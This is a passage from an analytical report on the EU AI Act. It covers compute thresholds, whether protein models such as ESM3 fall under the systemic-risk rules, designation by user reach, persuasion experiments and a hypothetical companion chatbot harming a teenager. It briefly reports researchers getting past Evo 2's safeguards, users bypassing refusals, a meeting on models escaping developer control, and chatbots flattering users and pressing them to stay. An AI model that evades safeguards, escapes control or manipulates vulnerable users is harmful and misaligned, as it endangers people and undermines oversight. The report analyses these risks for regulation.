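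The text does not fully support that reading. The Commission uses the annex to decide whether "a general-purpose AI model" has the necessary capabilities or impact, according to the version on Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* page. A language model that can also read DNA would meet that description, so the reference to biological sequences has a use even if pure protein models are excluded. Recital 110 likewise makes sense for a chatbot that explains laboratory methods to a novice. The critics have a stronger argument when they appeal to the law's purpose. If legislators worried about AI lowering the barriers to biological weapons, it is odd to exempt a model because it cannot generate text.

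### The compute figure

Qureshi and colleagues focus on the open version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters, because anyone can download and run it. They write that even the smallest version took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about ten times the indicative threshold of 10^23 for a general-purpose model.

This cannot be right. They give 771 billion training tokens, so the usual formula yields 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11), or about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Hayes and colleagues give the figure of 1.07 × 10^24 for ESM3 "at its largest scale", with 98 billion parameters. The token counts in Hayes and colleagues' 2025 supplement confirm this:

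| Version of ESM3 | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute by the formula (FLOP) | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.4 billion | 75 billion | 6.3 × 10^20 | No |
| Open | 1.4 billion | 300 billion | 2.5 × 10^21 | No |
| Medium | 7 billion | 560 billion | 2.4 × 10^22 | No |
| Large | 98 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | Yes |

The open version is therefore about 40 times below the compute threshold that Qureshi and colleagues thought it had passed. This strengthens their conclusion that the Act does not cover it, because it fails the indicative test on compute as well as on language. But it also weakens their proposal to drop the language requirement, since that change alone would bring in only the largest version. Users can reach that version only through EvolutionaryScale's online service, which filters requests for safety. The open version, which worries Qureshi and colleagues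 most, would still not be covered. Hopkins's argument is unaffected because it relies on the largest version.

The case for treating the open version as general-purpose under Recital 98 is also weaker. The model has more than a billion parameters, but 300 billion tokens is a modest amount of training data by the Commission's standards, since a one-billion-parameter model needs about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP.

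Compute may be a poor filter here anyway. The large version took about 1,600 times as much compute as the small one, but scored 0.88 out of 1 on a standard test of structure prediction, compared with 0.78 for the small one. Hayes and colleagues found a wider gap on difficult design tasks, where the larger models did much better after further training.

### How much danger biological tools add

The case for regulating such models depends on how much they add to what an attacker could already do. Qureshi and colleagues summarise *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues, 2025) as arguing that today's biological tools are highly capable but unlikely to raise real-world risk, and that there are few robust models for assessing that risk.

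Qureshi and colleagues disagree. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to carrying it out, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. An attacker has to succeed at every step, so small gains at several steps multiply. As a hypothetical example, if each step independently has a 50 percent chance of success, the whole attempt succeeds about 0.8 percent of the time. If a tool raises the chance at four steps to 60 percent, the overall chance roughly doubles, to about 1.6 percent.

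The same arithmetic shows why sceptics are unimpressed. If one of the other steps succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, the tool still doubles the overall chance, but only from about 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 31,000. Laboratory work may be such a step. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, a review by a security nonprofit, says there is a significant constraint in the gap between what AI can compute and what people can carry out in a laboratory. Qureshi and colleagues concede that their chain simplifies how hard it is to obtain materials, use a laboratory and avoid detection. Their ratings are also subjective judgements based on ESM3's documentation, not on experiments.

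Others are more worried than Peppin and colleagues. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues argue that biological tools could help at several stages of weapons development and that the danger is growing quickly. Later work by Richard Moulange, a member of that group, links specific abilities of these tools to specific steps. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, thinks biological tools may be more dangerous than chatbots. This could be because, as Hopkins explains, chatbots mainly increase the number of people able to attempt an attack, whereas biological models could also make the worst attacks more severe. Evidence that biological tools do little for novices would therefore not show that they are safe, because the main threat may come from experts.

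The most direct evidence comes from the outputs of Evo 2, a model of DNA. *Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna et al., 2026) reports that researchers got around the model's safeguards and obtained sequences closely resembling those of dangerous human pathogens, even though the developers had withheld some training data. The paper presents this as an empirical demonstration of the risk. The result shows that the safeguards were weak, but a sequence is still a long way from a working organism.

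Combining AI agents with biological tools may create risks that neither poses to the same degree alone, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A general-purpose agent can plan the work and operate specialised software that its user does not understand. The Act partly covers this combination, because the provider of a systemic-risk model has to consider the tools the model may use. If the agent runs on a smaller model, nobody has to assess the agent or the biological tool.

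This evidence is a reasonable basis for asking developers of the most capable biological models to check their models for risks, which Article 55 would require first. It does not show that ESM3 makes an attack likely. Restricting access would need better evidence, at least for models with many peaceful uses.

### Four remedies

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine. Under the corrected compute figure, these remedies would affect the two most important versions of ESM3 differently.

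| Remedy | Large version | Open version |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission interprets generality broadly and designates ESM3 | Could enter the systemic-risk class | Could enter, though its lower capabilities make the case harder |
| The Commission removes the language requirement from its guidelines | Counts as general-purpose, with basic duties only | Still too little compute |
| Legislators amend Article 51 so that designation no longer requires generality | Could enter the systemic-risk class | Could enter, with the same difficulty |
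| The EU uses other laws, such as export controls | Could limit transfers abroad | Little effect on copies already downloaded |

They consider designation the easiest short-term remedy, but would prefer to combine it with new guidelines. Combining them is sensible, because designating a protein model while the guidelines still imply that it is not general-purpose would invite a court challenge. They suggest that the guidelines could include a test for models that perform many distinct tasks within one field. Such a test could cover the open version if it did not also require 10^23 FLOP, whereas dropping the language requirement alone would not. Hopkins likewise prefers general guidance to decisions on individual models, since a model that nobody brings to the AI Office's attention would remain unregulated.

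Amending the Act would be slower, but the Commission would no longer have to argue that a protein model is general-purpose to address the danger it poses. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that export controls target transfers across borders and do little about people inside the EU.

The 2023 US executive order on AI required developers of models trained mainly on biological data to report at a compute threshold a thousand times lower than for other models, as NTI's *Risky Business* describes. The government later revoked the order and, according to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* by Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, did not replace the biosecurity provisions. The same ratio in the EU would give biological models a systemic-risk threshold of 10^22 FLOP. That would include the medium and large versions of ESM3, but the open version would still fall below the threshold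 by a factor of about four.

Another option is to control the training data. Ruiz Serra and colleagues discuss a proposal to restrict access to a narrow set of high-risk biological data and leave the rest open, which would burden far fewer researchers than rules for every large biological model. They consider the restriction necessary but insufficient, because the Evo 2 case suggests that developers can build capable models without the withheld data.

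### The burden on ordinary science

The main objection to a wider definition is that it would hamper useful research. EvolutionaryScale reports that BioNTech and InstaDeep used an earlier ESM model to flag all 16 Covid variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. Academic organisations had contributed to 85 percent of the 383 biological models that Ruiz Serra and colleagues analysed, and a university group is less able than a large company to prepare compliance documents.

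Hopkins replies that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties, and that the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. The exemption protects scientists but undermines the proposal because, as Ruiz Serra and colleagues conclude, it leaves research models largely outside the Act's practical reach, even when they would otherwise be covered. Unless legislators also narrowed the exemption and placed more of the burden on universities, a wider definition would mainly affect companies such as EvolutionaryScale, even though an openly released academic model could be as useful to an attacker as a commercial one.

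Article 55 calls for state-of-the-art evaluations, but Ruiz Serra and colleagues find that the methods EU law presupposes for assessing biological models do not yet exist. A provider brought into the class now would have to devise much of its own testing. The researchers suggest that an independent scientific group advise the Commission on assessment tools and biosecurity risks.

The report comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and is the nearest thing to an official response so far, although it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. During the 2025 consultation, the Commission said it would update the guidelines as technology developed, but by early December 2026 there was no sign that it had changed the language requirement.

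The Commission has been more active in biotechnology law, and proposed a European Biotech Act on 16 December 2025, LexBlog reports. Ruiz Serra and colleagues explain that the proposal includes screening and reporting of suspicious transactions in biotechnology products that could be misused. These checks apply when someone tries to obtain physical materials, so they could help regardless of which model an attacker had used. But they would not require developers to test biological models before releasing them.

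## Designating a model for its number of users or other qualities

The main defense of the regime against its critics is designation, the Commission's power to add individual general-purpose models below the compute threshold to the systemic-risk class. As written, this power covers an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3 and perhaps a mediocre chatbot with fifty million users. It covers a protein model such as ESM3 only if the Commission first decides that the model is general-purpose.

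### The seven criteria of Annex XIII

Only one of the seven criteria in Annex XIII is training compute.

| Criterion | Example of a model it could bring in |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | A very large model that had a short training run |
| Quality or size of the training data | A small model trained on unusually good data |
| Training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use | A model just below the threshold |
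| Types of input and output | A language model that also reads biological sequences |
| Benchmarks and other tests, adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | A small reasoning model that performs as well as a large one |
| Reach in the EU's internal market | A model available to thousands of European firms |
| Number of registered end users | A popular chatbot that runs on a small model |

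The Commission must take these criteria into account, but the annex gives them no weights. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page refers to an "overall assessment", so a model need not score highly on all seven. But a provider can't work out in advance whether its model qualifies under these criteria, as it can with training compute. The Commission may specify and update the criteria by delegated act.

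Reach is the only criterion with a numerical threshold. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market if at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. This presumption is much weaker than the one based on compute, which classifies a model as posing systemic risk unless its provider rebuts it. A model with 10,000 business users satisfies one criterion, but its provider's obligations don't change until the Commission designates it. The provider doesn't have to report the number of users, because the duty to notify applies only to models with high-impact capabilities.

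The number of business users is also an odd measure of how many people a model affects. A model used by 10,000 accounting firms with five employees each meets the presumption with 50,000 users, while a chatbot with five million private users and few business customers does not. The annex sets no threshold for private users. An open-weight model that people download without an account may have no registered users. The Act also doesn't define a registered business user, so it is unclear whether a downstream provider's customers count towards the underlying model's total.

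### Alerts, decisions and reassessment

The Commission can start a designation on its own initiative or in response to a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. It recruited 60 independent experts for the panel, with no more than three from any one country, for renewable 24-month terms. Several of them have worked on the questions in dispute. Markus Anderljung co-wrote the study that recommended using compute as a first filter, and Lorenzo Pacchiardi led the work on capability profiles for modified models.

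According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. Springlex's copy of the panel's rules, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), requires a simple majority of the members, so 31 of the 60 have to agree. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may request information from the provider or evaluate the model, but the alert does not oblige it to act.

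Article 52 mentions only the first kind of alert, about a concrete identifiable risk, as a trigger for designation. This limit has little legal effect because the Commission can always act on its own initiative, but it is poorly suited to harm from mass use. For example, a slight political slant in the answers that millions of people receive may matter, but the panel would struggle to present it as a concrete risk.

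A provider that asks for a reassessment after the six-month wait must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision, such as a large fall in the number of users. It would have to go to court to argue that the European Commission was wrong from the start. The Commission must consider the request but doesn't have to reassess the model. If it does reassess the model and confirms the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

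### Whether reach is enough on its own

The Act is inconsistent about whether a weak but popular model can qualify as a systemic-risk model. Under Recital 111, a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". But Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, and treats reach only as a way such a risk can affect the market. Even Recital 111 starts from the premise that systemic risks result from "particularly high capabilities".

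Recital 111 would not be enough by itself to justify designating a model mainly for its reach, because a recital helps courts to interpret a law but cannot override its articles. However, Article 51 and Annex XIII, which are binding, also support such a designation. If high-impact capabilities were always necessary, as Hacker and colleagues conclude, the words "or an impact" in Article 51 would be redundant. The European Commission has also described designation as a way to capture models with an equivalent impact, and listed the number of users among the criteria. On balance, the text permits a designation based mainly on reach, but a provider would have a serious argument against it in court.

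A different problem would arise after the designation, because the definition in Article 3(65) also limits which risks the provider has to address. Suppose the Commission designates a mediocre chatbot because its biases reach fifty million users. The provider could argue that weaker and stronger models share all of these biases, so none of them is specific to high-impact capabilities. It would still have to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but it might not have to address the biases that led to the designation. It is therefore safer for the Commission to use reach as a supporting reason for designating a model that is also fairly capable.

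### Small effects on many people

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for taking reach into account. They wrote the paper for the Joint Research Centre as outside experts, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

In their threat model, a chatbot influences which information its user sees and how that information is framed, which over time can slightly change what the user knows and believes. If very many people use the same model, these small changes add up to an effect on society. As a hypothetical example, a model that changes the mind of one user in a thousand on some question affects 50 people if it has 50,000 users, and 50,000 people if it has 50 million.

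Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with biases, and they give four examples:

- A model argues against AI regulation whenever users ask about it, and sways some of them.
- A model reinforces gender stereotypes when it helps people write stories.
- A model favours American cultural norms, which makes societies more alike and serves less-represented groups badly.
- A model gives misleading answers about climate change.

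The harm comes from ordinary use and does not require a frontier model or a malicious user, so a provider that tests only for dangerous capabilities would not find it.

Röttger and colleagues concede that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes" and that its risks are probably less severe than those of frontier capabilities. But experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, whereas Röttger and colleagues think that risks from reach are "almost certainly materialising right now". How much the concession weakens their case depends on the purpose of the systemic-risk rules. If the rules were meant only to prevent catastrophes, leaving out popular but weaker models would matter little. But Article 3(65) also covers harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and widespread bias can cause such harm without a catastrophe.

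Röttger and colleagues did not insist on a reach criterion, which would burden more providers and could distract from frontier risks. The AI Office would need experts on social effects as well as security, and some countries would regard rules about bias as political. They also asked whether the duties would help once a popular model was designated. They found most commitments in the third draft of the Code of Practice general enough to cover bias, since a provider could report bias tests alongside tests for dangerous capabilities. Other commitments, such as protecting the model's weights, would do little about bias.

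Their study leaves out the effects of AI in general, such as job losses, because the Act regulates particular models. It also leaves out models used in critical settings such as hospitals and banks, where even a model with few users could pose a large risk.

### How to count users

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who reads an AI-written article. Without this limit, practically every internet user would count toward the reach of the major models, making the measure useless.

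This limit, however, leaves out people who are affected by a model but don't use it. If 100,000 recruiters use a model to rank 20 million applicants, its reach under this definition is 100,000, even though its biases harm the applicants. The rules for high-risk systems should eventually deal with hiring, but the problem remains in areas those rules don't cover, wherever one person uses a model to make decisions about many others.

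The method of counting users depends on how they access the model. Many use a chat interface, such as a website or an app. Developers can also connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API).

| Access | Whom the host counts each month | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface with accounts | Registered users who send more than N requests | Someone has to choose N |
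| Chat interface without accounts | Internet addresses that send more than N requests | One person can have several addresses |
| API | Account holders who make more than N requests | One account can serve an app with millions of users |

N is the number of requests that separates real use from a brief trial. Röttger and colleagues suggest setting it above one but low enough to include casual users.

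Röttger and colleagues would correct the undercount for APIs by adding the users reported by app operators to those reported by the model's provider. If a homework app with 3 million users has a single account with the provider, the provider reports one user and the app's operator reports 3 million, for a total of 3,000,001. Someone who uses the same model through different services may be counted more than once, but the researchers expect such double counting to be negligible.

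Each host would send the authority a monthly file with user numbers for each general-purpose model it offers, and the authority would add up the figures by model. Two thresholds would limit the work:

- **Reporting threshold:** only hosts with at least a certain number of users, probably in the thousands, would have to report. Röttger and colleagues expect this to cover hundreds of companies. The authority could adjust the number to capture, say, 90 percent of all use.
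- **Trigger threshold:** reach would become a relevant factor only for the most widely used models, for example those with millions of users across all hosts.

They don't propose exact figures because almost no public data exist on how many people in the EU use each model. They suggest that reporting begin several months before the authority sets the thresholds. A host that crossed the reporting threshold would have to keep reporting until it could show that it had fallen back below that level.

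They think cheaper sources of data would not work. Downloads and internet searches measure how popular a model is but not how many people use it in a given month. Surveys fail because ChatGPT users usually don't know which model is answering them.

The proposal is technically plausible, and companies should already have much of the data, since they normally track their users. Its weakness is legal, because Röttger and colleagues use "provider" more broadly than the Act does. They apply it to anyone who makes a model available, including a cloud company that hosts Meta's Llama models. Under the Act, Meta is the provider, and the cloud company isn't necessarily one. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act allows the authority to demand reports from such hosts. Without those reports, the user count would work for closed models that only one company offers, but not for popular open-weight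 models.

### Do chatbots shift opinion at scale?

Röttger and colleagues cite no experiments on how biased models affect their users, but others have run some. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues had 299 Americans talk to a chatbot with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none. The participants formed opinions on little-known political topics and divided up an imaginary city budget. Those whose chatbot had a slant moved towards it, even when it conflicted with their own party's politics.

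A much larger experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive and had a larger effect than model size. This supports the claim that a model need not be at the frontier to influence people. However, the chatbots in the experiment were set up to persuade, unlike most commercial chatbots.

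Röttger and colleagues are concerned with the gradual effects of everyday chatbot use, which neither experiment tests directly. In both, the researchers asked people to discuss political questions with a chatbot. Most people probably seldom discuss any given policy with one, so an unintended bias may change fewer minds than these experiments suggest.

But even a very small effect could reach many people. Western Standard's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strict digital oversight* reports that ChatGPT's search functions alone had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. At the invented rate of one changed mind per thousand users, about 159,000 people would change their minds. The real rate is unknown, and other sources of information might cancel out part of the effect. Having more users also doesn't increase the share of users affected, only the share of the population.

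The choice of topics probably matters too. Fisher and colleagues chose questions on which few people had firm views, and asked participants to work on them with the chatbot. Bias may therefore have the most influence when users know little and ask for help, but a short experiment cannot show what happens over months of ordinary use. Two of the other harms on the list do not depend on political persuasion. A model may serve speakers of a small language badly, or keep writing stories in which the nurse is a woman and the surgeon a man.

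### Whether the Commission uses the power

The Commission has had the power to designate models since August 2025. Article 52 also requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. As of early December 2026, the Commission's pages show no such list and no designation of a model below the compute threshold. Some commercial websites have reported a list from May 2026, but nothing from the Commission confirms it.

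The lack of designations does not prove that the power is useless, because the rules were new, the Commission could not fine anyone in the first year, and the largest models are already in the class because of their compute. But designation was also not a priority, since the internal note from February 2026 that LexisNexis summarises listed the criteria for systemic risk among the items that could wait. A delegated act on Annex XIII could give the criteria weights or add a figure for private users. Without such an act, each designation requires a new judgement that the Commission must be able to defend.

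The European Commission appointed the panel's members only in June 2026, ten months after the rules began to apply. In October it convened a special meeting on three topics that concern the most advanced models: models that had escaped their developers' control, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. The Commission's accounts of that meeting and of the regular one in November mention no qualified alert.

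The AI Office is also short of staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people in late July. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge, who told a member of the European Parliament that the office had over 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit. The figures of 36 and more than 40 may refer to different dates or ways of counting. Either way, a few dozen people have to supervise the providers already in the class before they can look for models outside it.

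Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had trouble filling senior posts, including lead scientific adviser. By August 2026 that post had gone to Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers, which could alert it to a dangerous smaller model without requiring a large staff.

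The office has sent its first formal requests for information. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that they had gone to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The timing of that report supports Mätzler's date for the requests over Mondaq's later one. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman saying that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, and describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation. The Commission has not named the recipients of the safety questions, but Mondaq reports that they included some of the leading developers.

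None of these accounts mentions questions about user numbers or about models the Commission might designate. The requests concern duties providers already have. They could still lead to designations, since a company's answers may show that a model is more capable than its compute suggests.

Before August 2026, the Commission depended largely on what companies chose to share. In March, an official complained that larger providers were hesitant to give information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not yet led to access (The Decoder, *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). The AI Office can now demand information and access, so it can no longer cite a lack of legal powers if it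 fails to examine a model below the threshold.

The Commission could follow its own precedent in designating a model for its number of users. On 31 August 2026, it designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act because the service had reported more than 45 million monthly users in the EU (Erkul Dayanc, 2026, *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*). That figure counts users of the service, but a designation under the AI Act would need the number of users for each model behind it.

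## Harm that depends on how and where a model is used

The compute threshold and designation both apply to models, but people use those models through products. The same language model can run inside a recipe finder, a tool for assessing asylum claims and a companion app that simulates a romantic partner, and its mistakes matter far more in some of these than in others. Some critics conclude that the EU should focus on uses rather than models. Defenders of the Act answer that its rules for high-risk systems already deal with uses, so the model chapter does not have to.

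### Whether risk belongs to a model or to its use

In a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for looking at how models are used. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a friendly email that invites the reader to click on a link. The text can be the same whether the link leads to a shop or to a page that steals passwords, so the model lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud. Refusing all such requests would also block honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email filters.

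Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, makes a legal version of the argument in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported the paper. Ebers argues that the provider of a general-purpose model cannot foresee or reduce the concrete risks of every product that other firms build on it. Even bias depends on the setting. When Google's Gemini drew black Vikings and female popes, the diversity might have suited an advertisement but was historically wrong. Ebers accepts that model providers should give downstream firms the information they need, but he objects to Article 55 because he thinks it regulates a technology rather than the risk of an application.

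CCIA's members include companies that would benefit from weaker model rules, but Ebers is just as critical of the rules for uses. His complaint that providers had no guidance on what a systemic risk is has become weaker since 2024, because the Code of Practice now names four such risks and sets out a procedure for finding others.

The main reply is that nobody can check every use. If 5,000 apps run on one model and a tester needs two weeks per app, checking them all would take about 190 years of work. Testing the model once for a flaw that all the apps would inherit takes far less work. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, adds that duties should fall on those who can control and foresee the risk. A model's developer controls the training data and the built-in safeguards, and can foresee general dangers such as help with writing malware. A deployer controls who uses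 the product, for which tasks, and whether a person checks the results.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists no duty for model providers outside the systemic-risk class to reduce risks before release. Teichmann therefore goes too far in reading Article 53 as imposing that duty on every provider.

The two sides are concerned with different dangers. The phishing email is harmful only because of its context, and many models can write one. Fewer models are skilled at breaking into computer networks, and a developer can test for that skill before anyone decides how to use the model. A model can also do damage that no customer asked for, as several did during tests in 2026. Ebers, like Narayanan and Kapoor, is therefore right that rules for models are not enough, but that is no reason to drop them.

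### What makes a system high-risk

A system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Otherwise, it is high-risk only if it is intended for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

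Whether a system in the second group is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, which Mondaq summarises, the provider has to assess that purpose before putting the system on the market. A system intended for ranking job applicants is high-risk even if no customer ever uses it, and even if a manager makes the final decision. A system intended for a purpose outside the list is not high-risk, but a customer who changes the purpose can take on the provider's duties. For example, a supermarket that turned a general writing assistant into a tool for ranking applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system.

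Ebers thinks the closed list is both too broad and too narrow. It can cover a tool that only finds duplicate records in a hiring database, although the provider can claim an exemption if it documents its reasons. It leaves out robots that chat with elderly people in care, and apps that recommend exercises or diets, unless they count as medical devices. Both can affect a person's physical and mental health. He also found no explanation of how the legislators applied their own criteria when choosing the eight areas, and calls the result a political compromise.

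Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III, based partly on whether they have already caused harm, but only within the eight existing areas. Companionship is not one of them, so only the legislators could add it.

The high-risk rules also do not apply yet. The 2026 amendment postponed the rules for Annex III uses to December 2027 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026) and those for Annex I products to August 2028.

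### A companion chatbot and a distressed teenager

Suppose a laboratory trains a general-purpose language model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the compute threshold. A small firm in Tallinn uses the model to build a companion chatbot that remembers what users say, agrees with nearly all of it and asks them not to leave. A lonely 15-year-old talks to the chatbot for four hours a night and one night writes about wanting to die.

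Families in the United States have sued over cases like this. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app offers conversations with fictional characters, after the death of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and several others. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. A settlement does not establish what caused a death, so the allegations in these cases are serious but not yet proven.

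Experiments provide a little evidence about milder harm. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. The study also provides little evidence about teenagers.

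The Act spreads its duties over the example as follows:

| Party | What it has to do | What it does not have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory (model provider) | Document the model, inform the app firm, have a copyright policy, summarise the training data | Test how the model answers a suicidal user, watch how apps use it, report incidents |
| App firm (system provider) | Tell users that they are talking to a machine, obey the bans, alert the authorities if it has reason to think the app is dangerous | Run a risk-management system, test the app before release, arrange human oversight, monitor it systematically |
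| Teenager (private user) | Nothing | Anything a deployer must do, since deployers are professional users |

The app is not classed as high-risk because friendship is not one of the purposes listed in Annex III. In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas, a member of the forum that advises the Commission on the Act, explains that Annex III is meant to cover systems used to judge people, for instance to decide who gets a job or a loan. The app's invented friend is not used to judge anyone.

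Small changes to the product could change its classification. If the firm advertised the app as a treatment for depression, it might be a medical device and, through Annex I, a high-risk system. An app that inferred emotions from the user's voice could fall under the biometrics category, but one that infers them from typed words does not, because the Act defines emotion recognition as requiring biometric data. The teenager's actual reason for using the app does not affect its classification, even if thousands of others share that reason.

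The most useful provision here is Article 5's ban on systems that exploit a person's age or disability and distort their behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies to systems that have this effect, even if the firm did not intend it. But an authority would have to prove that the app exploited the teenager's age and materially changed what the teenager did. The ban also does not require the firm to run any particular test before release.

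A national authority would normally have to bring the case, because the AI Office supervises an app like this only if the same company or group also makes the model or the app is part of a very large platform. The European Commission warns that enforcement depends on member states giving their authorities enough resources.

The regime would address this harm only somewhat better if the model were larger. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the laboratory would have to assess systemic risks, and the Code gives risks to public mental health as an example. But the laboratory could still argue that the danger is not specific to high-impact capabilities, because a much weaker model can flatter a lonely teenager just as well.

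Other laws do apply. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million under the GDPR, partly because the app had no effective age checks. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, the teenager's family could claim compensation for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. Neither law requires the laboratory or the app firm to test beforehand how the chatbot responds to someone in despair.

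### What firms must report after an incident

If the teenager is hurt, the flaw may lie in the model, in the firm's instructions to it, or in the combination. Finding out requires firms to share what they know. Meyers and colleagues compare the duties of each kind of provider and find that they stop at the smaller models:

| Provider of | Has to monitor after release | Has to report to the authorities |
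|---|---|---|
| A high-risk system | Yes, under a written plan | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days |
| Any other AI system | No | If it has reason to believe that the system presents a risk |
| A systemic-risk model | Yes | Serious incidents, without undue delay |
| Any other general-purpose model | No | No |

For high-risk systems, a serious incident includes a death, serious damage to health, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must investigate the cause and correct it. Deployers who notice such an incident must tell the provider immediately. These duties apply only to high-risk systems, so they will have little effect before December 2027.

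Meyers and colleagues call the bottom row surprising because the maker of even an ordinary chatbot has some duty to the authorities, while the maker of the model inside it has none. They suggest this may be because model providers often cannot tell what went wrong in somebody else's app and legislators wanted to spare smaller providers from monitoring all their customers.

That works for a mistake in a single app, but badly for a flaw in the model. Suppose a model encourages self-harm once in every 100,000 conversations, and 200 apps built on it each host 50,000 conversations a month. Each app firm will see about one case every two months and may dismiss it as a one-off, though there will be about 100 cases a month across all the apps. The laboratory is best placed to notice the pattern if it hosts the model itself. If it has released the weights for anyone to download, it may see none of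 these conversations, and a duty to monitor them would achieve little.

The Tallinn firm may also report a problem with its app to the Estonian authority without telling the laboratory, or the laboratory may learn of the problem and not warn the other 199 firms. Meyers and colleagues find that even the provider of a systemic-risk model has no specific duty to inform the firms that build on it. A contract can create that duty, and for high-risk systems the Act requires a written agreement between the system provider and its suppliers on information and technical help. A companion app is not a high-risk system, so its maker gets only the information and help it can negotiate.

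### General-purpose assistants and agents

The intended-purpose test depends on a product having a purpose. A general assistant can mark exams, compare job applicants and plan a birthday party, and its provider may advertise it for all of these uses or for no particular use.

According to abeldantas, paragraph 12 of the May 2026 draft guidelines treats a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as able to do anything, unless the provider genuinely limits or excludes the high-risk uses. A line in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests the opposite. The large model providers object that this would make nearly every general-purpose product high-risk, because each can do some listed task. In abeldantas's view, they misread the paragraph, since a provider can avoid the high-risk classification by blocking those uses, and companies already train their models to refuse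 requests for help with weapons.

The reply is fair, but it understates how hard exclusion is. Users have repeatedly found ways around refusals. Help with ranking job applicants is also harder to block than help with making bombs, because a request to compare two short biographies looks harmless. And if the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model to remove the restriction. A regulator would have to decide how easily users can bypass a restriction before it no longer counts as genuine.

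Under paragraph 12, the distressed teenager's protection would also depend on the product. A general assistant that could mark exams might become high-risk as a whole, and its provider would then have to manage foreseeable risks to users' health. The companion app would not be high-risk, because its one declared purpose is not on the list.

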